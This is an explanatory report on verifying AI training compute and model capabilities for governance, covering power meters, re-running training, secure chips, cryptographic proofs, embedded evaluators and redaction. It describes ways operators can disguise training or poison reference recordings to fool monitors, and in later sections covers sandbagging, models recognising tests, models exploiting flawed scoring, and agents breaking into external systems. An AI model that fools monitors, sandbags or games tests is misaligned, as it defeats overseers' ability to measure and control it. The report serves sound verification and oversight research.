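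A meter on the building's power supply would be much simpler to install than probes on thousands of chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter. Their program tracked the once-a-second rhythm in power draw during training, even as the rhythm drifted. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needed only two meter readings per second. Of eight ways to hide training, one worked well. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of the runs. The evidence comes entirely from simulated power traces, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

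In small training experiments, the successful disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. With 93% more, an unexplained 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if used for disguised training, would produce a model that ordinary training could match with about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also raised false alarms, wrongly flagging about 3% of work that wasn't training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 3,000 of Horinger's 105,000 newer chips at a time.

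Network traffic can help a verifier who is inside the building. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using indicators such as power use and network bandwidth. A verifier outside can see little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the internal network, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain. Ansari rates workload classification as currently deployable when the operator cooperates and near-term when the operator may be cheating. Ansari also rates power monitoring as currently deployable for detecting heavy computing in general and near-term for detecting AI in particular.

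### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A classifier that looks for training may miss disguises that its designers never considered. Scher and Thiergart suggested that the verifier instead record what permitted work looks like and treat everything else as suspicious. Kimpson tested this idea on an H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

A probe recorded 23.4 hours of the chip's supply current while the chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Other recordings contained prohibited training, either undisguised or under one of five kinds of disguise. The detection program learned only from recordings of permitted work. It scored how unusual each five-second window was and flagged windows that scored above a threshold. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that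 contained training, whether disguised or not.

Kimpson then ran the program continuously on a day of recordings, set to raise an alarm whenever three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. The recordings included 188 complete episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in which the chip alternated between training and permitted work. The program detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, however, which makes the low number of false alarms less impressive. There were none during the 28 minutes of text generation, but that is too short a test to rule out a rate of six an hour.

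The main weakness is the reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the program was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which a verifier would notice immediately. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the reference recording, the program can miss later training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The program then missed the best-disguised training run completely and raised no extra alarms. Testing it with ordinary training wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of that training.

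A verifier would therefore have to be present when the operator makes the reference recording. Nuclear inspectors who compare a warhead with a template similarly need to know first that the template is genuine. Kimpson also recommends recording on several days, because with a reference from one session, the program flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

It is unclear how well this would work in a real data center. Kimpson tested one chip and one small model, while a commercial operator may serve many models to customers whose demands change constantly, and the reference would have to cover all of this work. The disguises didn't adapt to the detector, and they didn't include the one that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to catch. The experiment also didn't use one probe for several chips. With a probe on each of 105,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean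 about 12,000 false alarms an hour. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The program was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI.

### Re-running part of the declared work

None of these signals confirms that a training run happened as the developer described it. To check this, a verifier can repeat part of the run, as Yonadav Shavit proposed in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data for each interval. The verifier later picks an interval, loads the saved copy onto trusted chips, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the two match, the verifier has good evidence that the developer did this part of the training.

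The verifier doesn't have to repeat much of the computation. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that operators could add to existing data centers. The design samples randomly from records that the operator has already committed to, so the operator can't prepare only the intervals that will be checked. If 6% of the intervals were false, a random sample of 50 would include at least one false interval about 95% of the time (1 − 0.94⁵⁰).

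Rerunning a computation honestly may not reproduce the original result exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions a prototype that handles this problem when a finished model answers questions. The workshop still listed evidence about the amount of computing used in training as a direction for future research.

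Re-running also requires the saved copies, the code and the data, which are the operator's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart would therefore do it in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order" between rival states. Re-running can confirm only what the operator declares, so an operator could provide genuine records for 94% of the chips' time and use the remaining 6% for something else.

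### Using power to limit the hidden remainder

Baker and colleagues suggest combining re-running with sensors such as power meters. The verifier would confirm the declared work, then check whether it accounts for all the computing that the measurements imply. This is difficult because operations use different amounts of energy. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the difference came from the number format, but the values being calculated also mattered, since calculations with zeros use less energy.

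If the declared work used less energy than the verifier thinks it might have, the operator can spend the difference on hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ (most energy an honest run could use − energy used without the hidden work) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Suppose the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues found that each 16-bit operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51. Each declared operation could therefore leave enough energy for about two hidden ones. The hidden work also needs free time on the chip. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, and the hidden work runs at twice the 16-bit speed in the remaining 58%. The hidden work would then equal 116% of the 16-bit work the chip could do over the whole period.

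This is an upper limit that no real operator may be able to reach. But in one pair of runs with equal energy use, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more, with each row below adding to the one above:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy use and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
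| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two realistic AI workloads | 7.1% |
| The chip was never cold and unused | 5.9% |

Re-running lowers the limit to 34% only if the verifier knows the chips' clock speed, and no deployable method can establish that yet. Without that knowledge, the limit stays near 100%. An operator could also violate the assumptions about hidden work that the two lowest figures depend on. Even 5.9% is a lot of compute at a large site. At full speed in 16-bit format, Horinger's newer chips could perform about 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the A100 result applied to them, 5.9% of that would be about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

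### Network taps and on-chip meters

A network tap copies the data that passes between chips so a verifier can compare it with the declared work. This could be much more precise than a power reading, but the data may include parts of the model. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the taps and the analysis to be confidential. Some versions could be added to existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chips. Working out from the traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared work is an open research problem. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps and re-running on one rack of H200s.

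Scher and Thiergart see promise in restricting network traffic instead of reading it. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. On its own, a group of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The method requires physical access but doesn't reveal any code, and Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough to implement it. Training methods that need less communication would make the restriction less effective.

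On-chip metering would count operations inside the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip that attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computing went into it. The receipts would pass from chip to chip, and a verifier could add them up from the random starting point of training to the finished model. In principle, the operator would reveal only the total. Unlike a power meter, this would show how much computing went into a particular model. However, if two results depend on the same earlier calculation, simply adding their receipts would count that calculation twice.

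Nobody has built such a meter. Ansari says on-chip metering still requires R&D and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years before enough chips have it. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a cheating operator. Ansari finds that, in general, the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature.

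### Disclosing how a company divides its computing

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes extending compute accounting to a whole company. Lifland wants AI companies to slow the development of more capable models, starting by regularly reporting how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and customers. An auditor would have to verify that the company used the computing visible to the auditor as it claims, and that it has no other computing. Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI development needs both checks, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips.

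*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes four steps. First, the company logs every job with its chip-hours, its owner or user, and details such as the code, model or data. Then it converts different chips into a common unit, separates "capabilities" work from everything else, and estimates how much computing sat idle. Next, it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capabilities work. Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure.

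Dean and Larsen don't think this basic method could withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure, though this is a claim about what future audits could achieve, not a measured error rate. How much an error of that size matters depends on the rule. In their example, slowing down means cutting capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. If the true figure were 26%, the company would still have made most of the cut. But 6% of a large cluster can be enough for a training run above the EU threshold, as the Horinger illustration showed.

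The auditor must also decide what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety, and they admit a precise definition is difficult. For example, a team might test a model for dangerous behavior and produce data that other researchers later use to improve the model. Dean and Larsen think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from work in the other categories. But to check that condition, an auditor would have to understand what each project was for, which can't be determined from power readings or a count of operations.

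### What the verifier needs access to

The most informative of these checks require the operator to grant access. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their probe to need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Kimpson's method would require the verifier to witness the reference recording, and re-running training would require the developer's saved records. Whistleblowers and interviews could add evidence but also depend on access to people inside. Cloud billing records, where they exist, are easier to obtain.

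These checks require access to the building and its records, but no tests of what the model can do. Operators worried about theft may still object, because they would have to trust the equipment as well as the inspectors. Re-running training puts copies of the model in a shared facility, and a network tap may pick up parts of it.

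## The access a capability test needs and how developers grant it

Power meters and billing records can help show how much computing went into a model, but someone has to use the model to find out what it can do. Scher and Thiergart list three requirements for a test result that a distrustful government could accept. The testers must have the right model, the test must not leak either side's secrets, and it must measure the ability in question. They regard the first two as mostly narrow technical problems and the third as a long-term scientific problem, partly because a model can do worse in a test than it would elsewhere.

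The developer's main secret is the model's parameters, or weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. The tester mainly needs to protect the questions. If the developer saw them early, it could train the model to fail them, and a detailed set of questions about making a virus could help people who want to make one.

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that outside testing depended almost entirely on trusting developers not to cheat. That is still largely true, although some testers now see far more than they did then.

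### Levels of access

A tester may have anything from a customer's account to a desk in the developer's office.

| Access | What the tester can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts, as any customer can | What users can get the released product to do |
| Interface without safeguards | Send the same prompts to a version that doesn't refuse or filter them | What the model can do when nothing blocks the answer |
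| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | What a customer or thief could turn the model into |
| Weights and internals | Run the model on the tester's own machines and examine its calculations | Which file produced the result, and possibly whether the model knows more than it writes |
| Training records and staff | Compare versions, read internal test results and question researchers | Whether the developer has a stronger model, and how training shaped this one |

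In the virus test described earlier, biologists grade the help a model gives. A tester with a customer's account would mostly get refusals, which show only that the safeguards work against that tester's wording. Someone else may find wording that gets past them. Testing a version without safeguards gives a better measure of the model's knowledge. If training has suppressed answers that draw on this knowledge, fine-tuning may restore them.

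A tester that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't have to trust the developer to run the model honestly. But testing one model can't show whether the developer has a better one that it didn't hand over. To find that out, the tester needs to examine records and talk to people.

### Testing without an agreement

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface. If the developer has also published the weights, outsiders can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and study its internals without the developer's permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tested the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a later group of DeepSeek and Qwen models without company involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A rival government could also test such models without the company's involvement. Publishing a model's weights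 almost satisfies the first two of Scher and Thiergart's requirements, because the tester has the file and can keep the questions private.

None of this works for a model that a developer uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise at this stage, often long before release. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. According to Apollo, a test of the finished model could not have caught this, since the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that outsiders can't test those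 procedures through an interface.

A government could look for indirect signs of a hidden model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies might notice the economic or military effects of a system much more capable than any declared one. But they think two important uses, cyber operations and AI research, would be hard to detect. A developer that used its best model only to build the next one would give outsiders very little evidence of it.

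This weakens any capability trigger that depends on public testing. A developer could avoid setting it off by delaying release while its own staff used a model well above the threshold.

### Linking a test result to a particular model

The simplest way to check that a submitted model came from a declared training run is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. Changing one parameter produces a completely different hash, and the hash is too short for anyone to reconstruct the file from it. When training ends, the developer calculates a hash of the weights and the code that runs them and gives the hash to the verifier. Before the test, the verifier calculates a hash of the weights and code on the test machine. If the two hashes match, the files are the same. The verifier can later repeat the comparison with the model that customers use.

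The check fails if the developer controls the machine that calculates the hash, because the developer could load a weak model and report the hash that the verifier expects. Hashes are also too strict for ordinary product development, because storing the same parameters at lower precision changes the hash. Scher and Thiergart observe that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest secure audit trails, which would record every change and could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. Some companies have tried similar records, but a verifier would still have to trust all the hardware and software that produced them.

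Linking the hash to the training run is harder. Scher and Thiergart propose that a verifier re-run part of the training and compare the hash of the result with that of the submitted model. But the hashes won't match if the rounding differences described in the previous section change even a single digit. The developer would need to make its training exactly repeatable, which could slow the training down, or the verifier would have to accept an approximate match between the weights at this step.

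#### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs agreed code and can attest to what it ran without revealing the data. A test inside one might go as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a test program and inspect its code.
2. The developer supplies encrypted weights, and the tester supplies encrypted questions. Only the protected environment can decrypt them.
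3. The chip calculates a hash of the code and weights it has loaded, and signs the hash with a private key stored inside it.
4. The program runs the test and releases only what both sides agreed to, such as a score.
5. The tester checks the signature and compares the hash with the one from training or from the released model.

This would meet the first two requirements together. Scher and Thiergart considered the problem nearly solved in theory for simple tests and estimated that a working version was one to four years away. One obstacle in 2024 was that the protection worked on only one Nvidia H100 at a time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone of a 400-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, would fill five of them. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips have largely removed this obstacle because they can encrypt the links between chips and protect a model spread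 over several of them.

Physical attacks remain a problem because the developer usually owns the building and has as much time with the hardware as it wants. Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia did not design the H100's protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which required physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel processors, on which Nvidia's protection partly relies, and could make unprotected AI work appear protected. A domestic regulator might accept that risk from a company with a lot to lose, but a rival state would have to assume that the other government had better equipment than a university laboratory. The rival state would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which installs the keys.

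More thorough tests are also harder to turn into a program that both sides accept. A fixed list of questions is easy to program, but a good tester changes plans after seeing the first answers. Fine-tuning and work on a model's internals would require both sides to agree on much more code and on which intermediate results the tester may see.

#### Repeating tests and sharing a data center

A verifier can also let the developer run the tests and then repeat a random sample of them. If the model is available to the public, the verifier can redo the tests through the public interface to check whether customers get a model similar to the one tested.

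Comparing scores is a weak way to identify a model. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and two testers each give it a different set of 500 questions from the same pool. Chance alone will often make the two scores differ by several percentage points, and a gap of up to about six would not be unusual. A developer could therefore replace the model with a slightly weaker one without the verifier noticing. Two quite different models can also have the same score.

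The two sides could instead test the model in a shared data center like the one Scher and Thiergart propose for re-running training. Testers could then work as freely as they would in their own facilities, with access to the weights if the developer agreed. Scher and Thiergart note that it may still be hard to verify that the developer has brought the right model, so the hash would still be necessary. They also mention a cruder option in which inspectors sit beside the developer's researchers and watch the tests, but the inspectors may see secrets and still can't be sure which code is running.

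They also suggest that two rival governments might jointly build an AI system to do the testing. It could run long experiments on the weights and report only the conclusion, but both governments would have to trust it more than they trust each other's inspectors.

#### Cryptographic proofs

A newer method uses cryptographic proofs and does not depend on secure chips. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that uses a zkSNARK, a short mathematical proof that a computer carried out a calculation correctly. The developer first commits to a model by publishing a value that works much like a hash, then sends a proof with each answer. The tester can check that the committed model produced the answer without seeing its weights, and the proof reveals nothing about them. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify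 compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

The main drawback is the extra computing. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that producing an answer with a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much work as producing the answer alone. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. At that speed, a ten-million-token test would take one chip about 25 hours. A long series of agent tests totaling a billion tokens would take about 105 days, or roughly a day if the developer could divide the work among 100 chips. That much computing is practical for an occasional test, but far too much for every answer a large company sells.

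FlashProve protects the developer's secrets better than the tester's. The developer sees the questions because it has to run the model on them, so the tester would need a fresh set next time. The proof also applies only to the model the developer chooses to commit to. If the developer committed to last year's model, every proof would be valid, but the results would not show what this year's model can do. A verifier would still have to connect the commitment to a training run or to the model the developer's own staff are using.

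### Inviting evaluators into the company

Developers have relied much less on these methods than on giving selected people more access. Outside teams used to receive a model shortly before release. OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that it gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. The assessors could then check whether late changes had affected the results, but they saw only the versions OpenAI supplied.

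METR's access to Anthropic grew in stages. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with important employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered a report from February 2026, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the report's public version. METR had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which each participating company provided its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could publish.

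In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six had company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with agreements for four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The terms differ considerably:

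| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with raw reasoning, including at least one internal-only model, and selected alignment tests |
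| What the company may remove | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | No results about internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms come closest to the last level of access in the earlier table. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, writes that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. Evaluators are more likely to learn that a model exists if they can hear about it in conversation than if they have to request it by name.

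OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal to executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. OpenAI must also approve each team member. METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers a single reinforcement learning run (training through trial and reward), OpenAI's largest so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

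Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the same view among many AI safety researchers. The criticism matters for verification because a team confined to an agreed scope can't rule out something important outside it.

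The narrow scope may matter less when a team has a specific claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommended this approach before the pilot began, but warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or companies ignored their findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) names four things to investigate, including whether training gives models an incentive to undermine oversight and whether models have done so during internal use. These claims are about how models behave, but the same design could suit a capability trigger. A developer would claim that none of its internal models had a given capability, and the evaluators would look for one that did.

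Payment is another concern. METR and Transluce do not take money from the companies for this work, although the companies provide computing or model access. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

### Redaction and delay

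Deep access helps the people who have it, but everyone else sees only what those people are allowed to publish. A disagreement about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows this. The public version said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

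METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a capability trigger Anthropic set for itself. Because the result was so close to the threshold, someone with only the public report would have been much too confident about whether the models had crossed it.

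METR then published its own findings on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the October agreement. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

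A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not give even the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

METR's report therefore counts as external verification for METR, which saw the evidence, but members of Parliament have to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if they think METR is competent and independent, and a disclosed redaction at least shows them where evidence is missing. A Chinese official would have little reason to take METR's word about an American company's model, and an American official would have just as little reason to accept a Chinese evaluator's report on the same terms.

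The October agreement should make such extensive redactions less likely. Its redaction categories include customer data, privileged legal communications and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Redacting architecture details could still make a compute figure harder to check, since checking it requires parameter counts and similar details.

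OpenAI's agreements restrict what outside testers can publish. Apollo can't publish something it learned only by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. Transluce can examine an internal-only model but can't publish results about it, so the public will learn least about the models that outsiders can't test any other way.

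OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosure periods before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains that OpenAI wants time to fix problems first. This is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit, but the obligations attached to a capability trigger should begin when the model crosses it. If the company keeps using the model internally during the disclosure period, the delay postpones safeguards as well as publication.

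### Government testing and the power to refuse

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, mostly through voluntary cooperation with developers. A government tester has some advantages over a nonprofit because it can use classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks to write questions and keep the questions and results secret. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had worked with the British institute and its American counterpart, alongside private evaluators.

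A developer can stop cooperating when it chooses. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. The institute therefore couldn't run its usual pre-release tests on that model, though White's letter in December still described the institute as an important partner.

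Embedded evaluators are in a similar position. They work on the company's premises, and OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months, so the company can decline to renew an agreement instead of ending one early. Evaluators gain some leverage by publishing what a company refused to show them, but they still don't have a test result. Unless a law compels access, a developer can withhold a model from testing, even though outside analysts can still see its chips and data centers.

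## Why a genuine test result can understate what a model can do

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose a developer lets outsiders test its model, and a hash confirms that they have the right one. If the model breaks into a practice computer network, the testers know it has that ability, and anyone can repeat the attack to confirm it. If the model fails, they know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time it was given.

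The floor set by a test result can be too high if some of the successes weren't real. When METR first scored OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), human reviewers then found that the model had exploited flaws in some of the tasks or their scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Reviewers can catch this kind of error because they have the successful attempts to examine, but they have no record of what else the model could have done.

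A model that can sometimes do a task may fail every attempt in a test by chance. If it fails 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, since a model with that rate would fail 50 times running about one time in twenty (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, someone who could make 100 attempts and recognize a success would almost certainly get one (1 − 0.942¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.997). Testers can reduce this uncertainty by making more attempts, but the result still applies only to the instructions and tools they used.

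Developers who want to avoid the burdens of a capability trigger want low scores, which are the hardest results for outsiders to confirm. A chip count, by contrast, shows an owner's total computing capacity, which puts an upper limit on the training the owner could have done.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance in a test through prompting, tools or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing setup unless it describes the elicitation. The paper cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools often succeed with a better setup.

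*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much of a model's ability testers miss by stopping it too soon. The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let each model process far more tokens per task than usual, had it summarize its earlier work when the record grew too long, and let it submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted each task ten times. In half of the attempts, the researchers told it after each submission whether the answer was right.

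| Test | Usual token limit | Extended limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

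The usual limits lowered scores a good deal on the first two tests and almost not at all on the last two. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right. A user who couldn't tell which submission was right would do worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they weren't. Hackers usually get this feedback, because they can see whether an attack worked.

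Hacking is also where the limits seem to matter most. McFadyen and colleagues had separate data on ten models attempting 71 hacking exercises, and every model was still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI cites another AISI test, a simulated attack on a network, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that score was a lower bound. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate the abilities of each generation by more than it did the last.

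The software around a model also affects its test score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when this software preserved the important parts of a long session. A tester who used simpler software would have recorded a lower score for the same model.

Testers sometimes have good reasons to restrict a model. AISI used to give models internet access in some hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the models used it to act against real targets, and AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing has resumed with tighter controls on internet access. These controls seem sensible, but the scores may understate what the model could do for an attacker who stole it and ran it without them.

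### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether arranged by the developer or done by the model itself. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers, set up to find out whether testers could detect it. One team prepared five language models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, which let the experimenters measure their real ability. The other three did not sandbag, though the team had given some of them harmless quirks, such as frequent use of double negatives.

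The second team had to identify the sandbaggers. It first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal calculations, but could not train them. It classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and was confident that only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, should be deployed. One of the honest models was a copy of a weaker model that the team already had for comparison and knew to be honest. The preparers had merely padded the copy to make it look larger.

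This contest resembles the case of a dishonest developer more than that of a scheming model, because people trained the models to underperform, so it is quite relevant to a trigger that developers want to avoid. But it had only five models and one team of testers, too few to estimate a detection rate, and the testers did better in a practice round with simpler models.

There is less evidence that commercial models sandbag on their own. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where it could see that high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none when Apollo removed the incentive. A model that doubts the threat is real has less reason to fail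 on purpose, so the result may not hold in a test with real consequences.

### Models that recognize a test

Many models can now distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured this in openly available models using AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, while an earlier study put humans at 0.819. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score by 0.05 to 0.17, about as much as making it at least ten times larger.

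Those models are small. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) states that the most advanced models can often recognize tests, and offers a tool that measures how recognizable each test is. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

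Recognizing a test doesn't have to change the result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a model trying to look safe would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

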